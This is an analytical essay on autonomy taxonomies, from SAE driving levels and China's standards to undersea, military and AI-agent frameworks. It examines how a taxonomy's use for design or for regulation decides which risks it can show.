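# How the purpose of an autonomy taxonomy decides which risks it shows

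## What autonomy scales record and the two jobs they are given

An autonomy taxonomy sorts machines into classes by how much they do without a person. Many taxonomies number their classes as levels, from less autonomy to more. Engineers and researchers have written them for undersea robots, aircraft, cars and weapons, and lately for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. People use these taxonomies to help design, buy and describe machines, and also to decide which machines a rule applies to. A taxonomy that does the first job well may do the second badly, because the two jobs need different facts in the label.

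Two kinds of car in San Francisco show what an autonomy level contains. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a trip by Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver, in his Tesla Model Y. The car drove itself along neighbourhood streets, past a construction zone on Geary Boulevard and up Twin Peaks, then parked at a viewpoint, while Hashimi stayed behind the wheel. Waymo's robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat.

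The car industry classifies both on a shared scale from Level 0 to Level 5. Hashimi's software, which Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is Level 2. It steers, brakes and controls speed, but the person at the wheel must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the car. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they need no human driver inside the areas the company has mapped. Hashimi breaks California law if he texts while the software drives, but a Waymo passenger is free to text during the ride.

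A car's level does not record how often the software is used, how it drives, how it checks the driver's attention, or how often it crashes. Hashimi estimates that he relies on the software about 95% of the time, but an owner who turns it on twice a year also has a Level 2 car. The software has five driving profiles, from "sloth" to "Mad Max", and all of them are Level 2. Tesla used to check that drivers were paying attention by requiring them to touch the steering wheel now and then. It now uses a camera inside the cabin, and the level has stayed the same. Neither Level 2 nor Level 4 specifies a crash rate. Uber's app scores its drivers on braking and acceleration, and according to TechSpot, Hashimi's score rose from 70% to 98% with the software driving, but his car would be Level 2 whatever the score.

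The thing a taxonomy classifies is called its unit of classification. Here the number applies to a driving system, not a company or a model of car. Tesla also has its own robotaxi service in Austin, and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by August 2026 those cars appeared to be running without supervision. If so, Tesla has systems on both sides of the line that separates Hashimi from a Waymo passenger.

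The scale orders its classes by who does the driving, which is compatible with building a Level 4 car from scratch. Because the classes are numbered, though, people tend to read them as stages that a product passes through. Waymo disputes that reading and calls the plan of growing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo competes with Tesla and has every reason to say this, and whether Tesla's route works is an engineering question that no scale can settle.

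### Where graded scales came from

The habit of grading machines this way comes from underwater work. In the 1970s divers were near the limits of depth and skill, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Fully autonomous robots did not exist, so the practical option was a remote-controlled vehicle with a mechanical arm, a human operator on the surface, and a computer that could take over parts of the job for short stretches. One experimental system at MIT let an operator teach an arm to unscrew a nut from a bolt, save the routine as "NUT-OFF", and run it later. The arm turned the nut, tugged it, and checked whether it had come free, repeating these steps until it had, and then returned control to the operator.

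*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) divides the range from manual to automatic work into ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it picks an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time. At level 7 it does the job and then reports what it did, and at level 8 it reports only if someone asks. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

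All ten levels describe how the operator and the computer divide the work: who proposes an action, who approves it, and who is told about it. An arm that unscrews a nut and an arm that cuts a gas pipe can therefore both be at level 6. Sheridan and Verplank left the task out of the levels deliberately, because they were studying operators. Their report treats the degree of automation as one factor in how well an operator controls the vehicle, and deals with the demands of the task separately.

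A single number also hides which part of the work the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and graded each one separately. A system that tracks every aircraft in a sector and computes which ones will come too close, but leaves the remedy to the controller, is highly automated in the first two stages and barely automated in the last two. An autopilot that holds whatever heading the pilot dials in has nearly the reverse profile. The two might get similar ratings on a single ten-point scale.

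Parasuraman and colleagues also intended their model for design. It was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They evaluate a proposed design mainly by its effect on the performance of the people involved, but also by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. The consequences of failure therefore influence which level is chosen, but someone who later sees only that level cannot tell what they were.

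Aviation adopted this approach. *Automation* (FAA, 2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low alongside requirements for what an automated system should provide. The scales for cars and AI agents are related, but they have come to measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys scales for agents, some of which grade the tasks the agent can perform, some the role the agent plays towards its user, and some the role left to the user. A "Level 4" on one scale is therefore not necessarily equivalent to a "Level 4" on another.

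### The two jobs, and the two errors of a trigger

A deployment scheme is a taxonomy made or used to help design, buy, describe or field systems. It works if the people involved mean the same thing by the same word. A buyer who orders a machine that waits for approval should get one that does, and its operator should know that it will wait. When a taxonomy does this job, the designer chooses the level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability and its operating environment.

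A regulatory trigger is a class or threshold that, once met, brings a legal duty, a review or a required safeguard. It has to separate the systems that need such measures from those that don't, which it can do without ranking them by level of autonomy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system but requires only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" (quoted in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025). How far a system exceeds that minimum doesn't affect whether it meets the definition.

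A trigger can miss a dangerous system, which then goes into use without the review that would have caught the danger, or it can catch a harmless one, whose maker then pays for a review that protects nobody. A miss mostly harms people near the system when it fails, while a false alarm burdens the maker and the customers who wait longer or pay more. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous systems but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the rule-writer has to sort systems by a property more closely related to how dangerous they are.

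Designers do not face a corresponding pair of errors. A scheme that puts a lethal machine and a toy in the same class does the design team no harm, because the team knows which one it is building and analyses the hazards separately. The problem for designers is misunderstanding. An operator who believes that the machine will wait for approval (level 5 on the undersea scale), when it will go ahead unless stopped (level 6), may not reach the button in time, which can also be fatal. Clearer descriptions or better training can fix this without changing any threshold.

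At least one set of agent autonomy levels has already been moved from the first job to the second. Feng and colleagues named their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) reuses those levels to sort an organisation's own AI agents into risk tiers. Levels 1 and 2 map to low risk, 3 and 4 to medium, and 5 to high. ARC has no legal force, but the tiers work as triggers inside an organisation that adopts it, since the top tier calls for controls such as third-party validation.

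If that mapping were the whole framework, an agent that can execute irreversible payments and stops for approval only in specified situations would be at Level 4 and rated medium risk. An agent that summarises public documents overnight, with nobody able to step in, would be at Level 5 and rated high risk. The first rating looks too low and the second too high. Liu and colleagues address the first problem by scoring twelve further dimensions, including whether actions can be undone and how many people a failure would reach. A top score on any one of them puts an agent in the high tier, so the payments agent moves up. The document summariser stays in the high tier because Level 5 is enough by itself. They describe their method as the most risk-averse one available, which amounts to accepting false alarms in order to have fewer misses. That choice is defensible for a trigger, but Feng and colleagues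 did not need to make it because they were describing what users do.

### Visible risks

A risk is visible to a taxonomy if two systems that differ only in that risk can receive different labels. Checking for this helps to predict where a trigger will fail. In the opening case, the driving levels show the danger that nobody is ready to take the wheel, because a car that relies on a watching human gets a different number from one that does not. They do not show the danger from aggressive driving, because Hashimi's car is Level 2 whether it is set to "sloth" or "Mad Max".

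An autonomy scale used to guide deployment can omit a risk without harm if its users manage that risk by other means. But when a scale is used to trigger rules, the omission makes it useless for that risk, because no threshold between labels can separate two systems that always get the same label.

An AI agent that deletes a customer database and one that drafts a memo can operate under the same approval rules, even though the deletion may be irreversible. The autonomy design determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself and how practical a rollback would be. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on agents in regulated settings, keeps two scales for this reason.

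Adding a second scale makes such a risk visible, but inspectors must be able to score it reliably. Cihon and colleagues separate impact (what an agent can do and where) from oversight (how people monitor and direct it). Three of their researchers scored ten applications by inspecting the code. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.65 on how far a human stays in the loop but only 0.30 on which actions the system can take, partly because developers add their own tools, which are hard to trace. This was a small pilot, and better instructions might close the gap. Still, the trained raters agreed less on the attribute closer to the harm, and a legal duty based on it will produce disputes.

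### One text, either job

The same paper can give an autonomy taxonomy both jobs. Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision, but they also propose "autonomy certificates" to govern how agents behave. Cihon and colleagues give reasons for measuring autonomy that range from engineering tasks, such as choosing fallback options and planning a phased rollout, to working out who is liable. A measurement may well serve several purposes, and problems arise only when someone assumes that success at one carries over to another.

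Armed forces use both kinds of scheme. The Pentagon, for example, has frameworks for the people who design its autonomous systems and a weapons directive that requires senior officials to review certain systems. A programme office that wants an autonomous drone may therefore have to decide how to divide the work between the machine and its crew, and also establish whose approval it needs before going ahead.

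## The case for one shared scale: the SAE driving levels

The scale that puts Hashimi's Tesla at Level 2 and Waymo's cars at Level 4 comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards for vehicles. People in the industry usually call the document that defines the scale J3016. SAE issued it in January 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is 41 pages long, nearly half of them definitions, but an engineer can find the level of a driving feature by answering five questions.

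### Five questions about one feature

A feature is something a driver or operator can switch on, such as a function that steers along a motorway. A feature is Level 0 if it neither steers nor controls speed continuously, and Level 1 if it does one of the two. It is Level 2 if it does both at once but a person still has to do part of the work of watching the road and responding to what happens there.

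A feature that does all the watching and responding is at least Level 3. The fourth question is who handles the fallback, which means acting when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. If a person must be ready to act, the feature is Level 3. If the system can always bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, the feature is Level 4 or 5, depending on the last question, which is where it can operate. A Level 4 feature works only within its operational design domain, while a Level 5 feature would work wherever an ordinary human driver could reasonably drive.

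| Level and SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person who is ready to take over | Limited |
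| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Super Cruise, a General Motors feature, steers and controls speed while drivers keep their hands off the wheel. It is Level 2, although it looks more advanced. None of the five questions is about where the driver's hands are. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, explained that Super Cruise is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so the driver has to be prepared for a car cutting in or something falling off the truck ahead. A camera monitors the driver's face, and the feature turns itself off if the driver stops paying attention.

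A traffic-jam feature can reach Level 3. It does all the driving in dense motorway traffic, and the person in the driver's seat may do something else. If it reaches a crash scene where emergency workers are directing all traffic to the exit, it alerts the person, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and hands over. Some of these features can also pull onto the hard shoulder by themselves, but they stay at Level 3 because they would still need the person on a bridge with no shoulder.

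A driverless vehicle that works only in a city centre is an example of Level 4. If part of the system fails, the vehicle switches on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and calls for help. Nobody on board has to do anything. It is not Level 5, because it cannot leave the city centre.

The kind of remote help a vehicle gets can change its SAE level, even when a pedestrian watching could not see the difference. Wendling described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If someone in an operations centre steers it round with a joystick, the vehicle is Level 3. If that person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is Level 4.

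### The level as the maker's promise

The SAE levels describe driving features, and one car may have several features at different levels. SAE International gives the example of a car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The level that applies at any moment depends on which feature is on. The phrase "a Level 3 car" is therefore imprecise unless the car can only operate at Level 3.

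The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. J3016 contains no test for checking the level, and its committee did not think a complete test was possible. A tester could watch a car drive perfectly for a year and still not know whether the manufacturer expects somebody to take over when a sensor fails. The manufacturer knows that, and knows from its development work how far it can trust the system.

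Poor performance doesn't automatically change a feature's level. A feature designed for Level 5 is still Level 5 after it meets a road it cannot handle. A prototype designed for Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and sometimes has to step in. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of J3016, treats the level and the operational design domain together as a promise from the developer to the public. This is a good way to read them because failing to keep a promise doesn't change what was promised.

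Companies face some consequences for misstating a product's level. Wendling pointed out that a company selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would expose itself to serious liability, and that its competitors would probably call it out. China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that provides remedies for misleading claims about a vehicle's level of automation, according to the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). But liability comes after the sale and often after a crash. Until then, a careless company can claim the same level for its product as a careful one.

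### What the committee left out

J3016 is a voluntary recommended practice. SAE International describes the levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". They set no requirements and do not measure performance. A feature that sometimes needs a remote person to handle the fallback does not meet the definition of Level 4. It is a Level 3 feature, but it may still be safe and perform very well.

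SAE calls the level numbers nominal, meaning that they name the levels without ranking them, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run on enclosed tracks for decades, are Level 4, but a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The committee acknowledges that it combined two separate matters, a feature's role and the conditions it works in, into one scale for simplicity. A proper description of a feature therefore gives its operational design domain as well as its level.

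Many safety devices fall outside the scale. The committee excluded automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane-keeping assistance because they step in only for a moment, and the driver's job is the same before and after. It excluded warning systems for a similar reason. Ordinary cruise control doesn't count either, because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. These exclusions fit a scale of who does the driving, but they also mean that a car that brakes by itself for a child in the road and a car that would hit the child can both be Level 0. An official who wants every new car to have emergency braking therefore has to ask for it specifically.

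### The defence of a common language

J3016 was meant to replace ambiguous terms such as "self-driving", which people use for a vehicle with no driver in it, for one whose occupants are not driving, and for one in which software does any part of the driving. Tesla's name for Hashimi's software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), might be accurate in the third sense but would be false in the first. "Level 2" makes clear that Hashimi must watch the road.

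"Autonomous" has the same problem. Some people use it only for Level 5, and others use it for every level. Roboticists have long used it for systems that make decisions without outside help, which would exclude a car that needs outside data to function. The committee advises against both words, along with "unmanned" and "robotic".

The levels let people who never meet work from the same description. An engineer building a Level 3 feature knows it needs an alert and enough time for a handover. The buyer learns that she may look away from the road but may not sleep. After a crash, an insurer can ask whether the feature was on and use its level to work out whether a person was supposed to be driving. Officials can write a rule for Levels 3 and 4, and manufacturers will know which of their products it covers.

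Wendling described J3016 as a convention that could have divided up driving differently. But she said it is comprehensive and coherent, and that its critics could not make their argument without its vocabulary. She compared it to a constitution, under which other SAE committees write more detailed definitions for subjects such as manoeuvres and testing.

She was much less relaxed about "Level 2-Plus", a term that some suppliers use for advanced driver assistance. She argued that there is nothing between Levels 2 and 3. A company cannot say that its feature does all the driving but makes occasional mistakes that the driver must watch for, because a driver who must keep watching is still driving. This is a good argument for a coarse scale. The person in the seat needs to know whether to look at the road, and a half-level would leave that unclear, even if engineers may be able to describe a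 system halfway between the two levels.

### How officials took it up

In 2013, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. The SAE task force largely adopted its levels and added a sixth for full automation. One stated purpose of J3016 is to settle "questions of scope" in laws and regulations, so officials who use the levels to decide which systems a rule covers are using them as SAE intended, even though the levels impose no requirements by themselves.

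The US Department of Transportation used all six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart*, that decision made J3016 the de facto global standard. Some American states' laws define "autonomous" in ways that, according to SAE International, correspond roughly to Level 3 and above. International bodies also separate these levels from the lower ones. Governments at a United Nations forum agreed in June 2026 on rules for Levels 3 and 4. *レベル３、４自動運転に関する国際基準*, a summary from Japan's transport ministry, gives their start date as around January 2027.

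A vocabulary that laws rely on should not change often, and most of the changes to this one have been additions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016) had 30 pages in its 2016 edition and has 41 in the current one. SAE worked with the International Organization for Standardization on the 2021 revision, in a group that SAE said had members from nine countries. The group removed American jargon, clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4, and added the distinction between driving a vehicle remotely and advising it. SAE's catalogue lists no newer edition. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), a companion scale for vehicles that cooperate with one another, still uses J3016's definition of the driving task.

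### China's version of the scale

China has its own classification, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. Reports of a new version in June 2026 seem to be mistaken. An article on the Chinese portal Sina that month, *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (天天值得买, 2026), describes the classification as about to take effect but gives the date as 1 March 2022. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, current to 21 November 2026, still describes the 2021 text as the foundation of Chinese law on automated driving.

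The Chinese scale also runs from 0 to 5 and divides the work in much the same way. Some of its names are plainer. It calls Level 2 "combined driver assistance", while SAE calls it "partial driving automation", and a buyer is less likely to mistake the Chinese name for permission to look away. Level 0 differs in more than name. China calls it "emergency assistance" and makes it a level for automatic emergency braking, leaving out cruise control and stability control, which cannot detect objects.

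The bigger difference is that the Chinese text sets technical requirements for each level. If the person in a Level 3 car ignores a request to take over, the system has to act to reduce the risk. Under J3016, an automatic stop for that situation is optional and lies outside the taxonomy. A feature that simply switched off some time after an unanswered request could therefore be Level 3 under J3016 but fail the Chinese requirements. The Chinese text also defines operating conditions more broadly, so they can include the state of the driver and passengers as well as the road and the weather.

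The classification is a recommended standard, so companies may depart from it, but in 2026 China attached mandatory safety standards to the levels. The Level 2 standard applies from January 2027 and covers functions, data recording and user training (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026). The standard for Levels 3 and 4 follows in July 2027 and leaves out automated parking (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). A system's level determines which standard it must meet, and the standard sets the safety requirements.

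### Koopman's case against teaching the levels

Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, thinks the levels are hopeless for educating the public. He makes the case in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, starting from a survey by the market research company J.D. Power, an MIT research consortium and a consumer education group. Respondents chose which of seven definitions best fitted the phrase "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". The researchers marked answers matching Levels 4 and 5 as correct. Drivers who thought they knew more about the technology scored worse, and the researchers concluded that the public needed more education.

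Koopman replies that the question was nonsense by the standard the researchers were citing. J3016 advises against the term "self-driving", assigns levels to features rather than vehicles, and reserves "full" automation for Level 5, so one of the two answers the researchers marked as correct was wrong. He asks what hope the average consumer has of getting this right if three expert organisations could not.

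The survey supports him less than he suggests. Its question used a phrase that J3016 rejects, so the answers don't show whether drivers would understand "Level 2 means that you must watch the road". His own experience is more troubling. He says he continually meets technologists, journalists and regulators who misunderstand the levels in substantive ways, and that he failed to write a summary the public could follow. Confused car buyers can do a lot of damage, and regulators who misunderstand the levels may also write their mistakes into rules.

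Wendling answered such complaints by saying that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". SAE has a simplified chart for laypeople, and she had heard few complaints about it. That is a reasonable defence of the standard's 41 pages, but it is hard to reconcile with the committee's guiding principles, which include being useful to the media and in public discourse, or with Wendling's expectation that some kind of icon for the levels will end up on the window stickers of new cars.

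Koopman and Wendling agree more about SAE's chart than one might expect. Koopman says any scheme for consumers must be clear from a single picture. Wendling admitted that SAE's designers had tried and failed to draw the job of watching the road and responding, which is what separates Level 2 from Level 3.

Short versions of the scale also lose detail. *Driving Automation Definitions* tells people that, at Level 3, they are not driving but will need to drive "if prompted in order to maintain safety". J3016 also requires them to react to an obvious fault in the car, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert sounds. Someone who had learned only the short version might wait for an alert before reacting.

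Koopman instead proposes operating modes based on the user's experience, sorted by who is responsible for driving, for driving safety and for other safety matters. J3016 gives a Level 4 prototype with a test driver the same level as a finished robotaxi, although only the prototype relies on a person in the vehicle to prevent crashes. A scheme based on responsibility would separate the two. It might also help with what Koopman calls the "level two loophole", in which companies describe such prototypes as Level 2 to avoid oversight. A survey could test whether drivers would understand his modes any better, but he does not cite one.

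### Risks that the levels cannot show

Koopman complains about people who misread the levels. But the levels don't show some risks even to a reader who understands every definition, because none of the five questions covers them.

The SAE levels don't measure how well a system drives, because none of them specifies a crash rate. Quality does influence the level indirectly, since a maker that doesn't trust its software to notice everything should keep the driver watching and call the feature Level 2. Beyond that, the level doesn't indicate how well the system drives, so regulators who want to know have to add their own measure. Sun Hang, one of the drafters of the Chinese standard for Levels 3 and 4, told 唐 (2026) in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* that it requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Inspectors are to review the maker's safety file and then run confirmation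 tests. The rules agreed at the United Nations use a similar benchmark, a competent and careful human driver.

The levels also don't show how severe a failure would be. A shuttle that drives slowly around a town centre and a feature that drives at full speed on a motorway can both be Level 4. The operational design domain includes speed and type of road, so a rule that refers to both the level and the domain could treat the two differently. The domain helps less with weight or cargo. A loaded lorry and a small delivery vehicle could have the same level and work on the same streets at the same speed, though a collision with the lorry would usually be far worse.

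The third gap is that the levels show whether a feature depends on a person, but not whether that person is fit to take over. J3016 defines roles by what the designer expects, so a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user" under its definitions. At Level 2, Wendling noted that drivers could defeat Tesla's old steering-wheel check by hanging a weight on the wheel. Tesla's switch to a camera did not change the level. Finding out what drivers actually do behind the wheel requires evidence from the road.

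China's new standard is meant to close this gap for Level 3. According to 唐, the car must check that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt, and must judge fitness to take over from at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head. Each round of checking may last up to 30 seconds. The standard requires far more monitoring than J3016 does, but a driver who nods off early in a round could in principle go unnoticed for most of it. The "several seconds" of further driving that J3016 provides for after an alert may not be long enough for that driver to wake up and understand what is happening on the road.

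## The case for dropping levels: the Pentagon's design frameworks

SAE's committee defends its levels as a common language for people who build, buy and insure cars. In 2012 a group of advisers judged military levels of autonomy by a similar practical standard and told the Pentagon to abandon them. They wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy and thought the levels were leading to worse machines.

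### ALFUS and its three scores

By the early 2000s several parts of the US military, including the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army Science Board, had their own autonomy scales. In 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, convened a working group to agree on common terms and measurements. The group later worked with the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which was planning the Pentagon's largest family of robots. After 17 workshops, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) set out the results. Buyers could use ALFUS to state how much autonomy they needed, and testers could use it to check whether a system had it.

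The group decided that a machine's independence from people means little unless one also knows what the machine is doing. A washing machine needs no help during a wash cycle, but it isn't highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore has three scores. Human independence depends on how much of the mission people spend intervening, how much of the plan they draw up beforehand, and how detailed their orders are. Mission complexity rises with the number of subtasks, the number of cooperating vehicles, and the amount of replanning. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, traffic, obstacles, and enemy fire.

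One proposed measure of the environment is the "solution ratio", the number of moves open to a robot divided by the number that would serve its mission. On a flat, empty field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only two moves out of ten are acceptable, it is 5, and if none are, it is infinite. The ratio could be the same on a wide bridge as on one barely wider than the robot's wheels, so the group proposed a separate grade for the robot's clearance.

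To score a whole mission, analysts break it into tasks, score the smallest ones, and average those scores to get scores for the larger tasks and then the mission. In one example, a vehicle on a reconnaissance mission has to move to a standoff position. This task scores 6 on one measure of mission complexity, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2, so its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. The arithmetic was still rough. It divided by the number of measures instead of the total weight, so two scores of 10 would average 11.

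The reference levels run from 0 (remote control) to 10 (almost no human interaction). At level 1, a person makes the decisions, supplies waypoints and is involved 66% to 95% of the time. At level 4, the person approves decisions and is involved 36% to 65% of the time. At level 7, the person only sets strategic goals and is involved 6% to 35% of the time.

The group doubted that anyone should combine the three scores into one number. Scores of 5 for the mission, 5 for the environment and 5 for independence add up to 15. Scores of 7, 2 and 6 also add up to 15, but a robot with those scores is doing a harder job in much easier surroundings. By 2007 the group had also renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

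### A brief to use autonomy "more aggressively"

The Defense Science Board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. In March 2010 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked it to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively and to identify obstacles, including "failures of imagination". Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory led the board's task force. Its members included retired senior officers and people from the arms manufacturers Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems.

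The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concluded that the armed forces were underusing functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing. It attributed this to poor design, badly coordinated research and the rush to deploy systems in wartime. Troops had often learned to use unmanned systems in combat, and no autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before reaching the field. Operators did not trust the systems to work as intended.

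These critics were promoting autonomy, and some worked for companies that supplied it. They objected to levels because they thought levels made autonomy harder to build and adopt. The dispute over levels therefore doesn't simply divide people who want more autonomous machines from people who want to regulate them.

### What the Board had against levels

The Board called levels "counter-productive" for design, mainly because they draw attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator. A programme that has to reach a given level builds the functions listed for that level. People have to do whatever those functions do not cover, and the programme may not have planned for the staff this requires. The Board found that it was not unusual for 170 people to support a single drone patrol.

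That figure is weak evidence against levels, though. The Board also traced the staffing to how the armed forces had acquired their drones, a problem that could have arisen with any scale or none. Engineers had designed the drones as remotely operated demonstrators, with little thought about what a computer might take over, and commanders then used them for jobs nobody had planned.

The Board also objected that levels imply discrete steps of machine intelligence. A drone can fly itself while a person points its camera, so it is at two levels at once. Parasuraman's four stages had already addressed part of this problem, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged that a person and a robot may control different parts of one system at the same time. But the top level of ALFUS requires "human level performance" and "omniscient" awareness of the situation, which supports the Board's complaint that such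 scales mix independence with intelligence.

One way to keep levels is to define them separately for each function. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, a study of how operators control several drones, did this for allocating tasks, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. This answers the objection about simultaneous functions, but it gives each drone four levels, so a buyer can no longer simply ask for "level 6".

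Finally, the Board thought levels encourage designers to choose one level for an entire mission. It said Sheridan meant his scale to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but others misread it as a plan for developing ever more advanced machines. The ALFUS group had partly anticipated this too, since it expected scores to vary during a mission, but it had not settled how to treat the variation. The objection therefore applies more to how programmes used scales than to the most careful scales themselves.

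Still, the Board had reason to worry about that use. In *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief*, Junker (2011) told Pentagon research officials that the goal was to reduce human control to defining the mission, and that the optimum number of supporting people was zero. The Board's response to this kind of thinking was that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. It also believed that levels were feeding commanders' fears of computers acting out of control, and that these fears were slowing adoption.

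### Dividing the work instead of grading the machine

The Board's replacement is a design framework without levels. Designers examine a system in three ways, which the Board calls views.

The "cognitive echelon" view covers the jobs at each rank. A vehicle operator controls movement and sensors, a team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation. For each job, designers decide what the computer does, what the person does and what they share. In the timeline view, they make the same decisions for the start, middle and end of the mission, because the best division of work may change.

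The last view covers five trade-offs that often determine how well a system performs in service. More autonomy can bring the benefits in the middle column below, but designers who ignore the trade-offs risk the problems in the right column.

| Trade-off | Possible benefit | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance or resilience | More precise results in familiar situations | Breakdowns when something unexpected happens |
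| Efficiency or thoroughness | Better use of computing power | Sticking to a plan that no longer fits |
| Central or distributed control | Action at the right rank | High cost of coordination |
| Local or wide view | The right detail for the area | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Short-term or long-term goals | More trust, because risks are managed to suit the mission | A breakdown in cooperation |

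### A drone over a convoy route

Suppose a drone has to watch a road for people planting bombs before a convoy uses it, as drones did in Iraq and Afghanistan. The mission commander has more roads to cover than drones. Software can propose which drone goes where, and the commander decides. The team leader then chooses one of several routes the software has generated and sets limits on what the drone may do without approval. One limit is that it must fly home if it loses its radio link.

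The software handles take-off and flies from waypoint to waypoint. The Board estimated that automating take-off and landing could cut the cost of operating a Predator, a widely used American drone, by 30%. Over the road, the software keeps the camera on target and flags suspicious objects, while an operator judges whether they matter. One person could supervise several drones at this stage. A designer who considered only this routine part of the mission might plan for one operator per several drones.

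Then two men start digging at the roadside. The operator has to work out what they are doing. The team leader decides whether to keep the drone on the men and send another one along the road, and the mission commander decides whether to stop the convoy. The computer now only calculates new flight paths. If the drone is armed, the Board wanted a person to decide whether to fire. An operator who had been supervising four drones now has to find someone to take the other three.

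If the radio link fails while the drone is following the men, the onboard computer has to make every decision. It applies the limit the team leader set before take-off and flies the drone home. This protects the aircraft, but the crew loses sight of the men, so the team leader might have done better to let the drone circle for a while and try to reconnect. After the drone lands, software can do the initial processing of its recordings before analysts take over.

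### What designers can see, and what they can miss

The drone's ALFUS score for this flight would depend heavily on what counts as interaction. If only steering counts, half an hour of it in a ten-hour flight is 5% of the time, which would put the drone above level 7 on that measure. If watching the video also counts, the figure is close to 100%. Neither figure would show a designer that the difficult half-hour began without warning and involved three people at once.

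Going through the mission phase by phase shows the designer when control changes hands, who must understand the situation at that moment, and what work automation creates. According to the Board, the growth in data from the Predator required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Designers also have to discuss brittleness, the tendency to fail when conditions change, before the system is in service. The Board took brittleness seriously because new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems had already contributed to friendly-fire deaths.

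The framework helps much less with protecting people outside the force. Everyone in the echelon view belongs to the military. The two men by the road may be planting a bomb or clearing a drain, but designers can complete all three views without estimating how often the system will lead a crew to mistake one for the other. The Board gave civilians no view of their own, though it listed avoidable collateral damage as a possible result of bad trade-offs, alongside higher staffing costs and underuse of the equipment.

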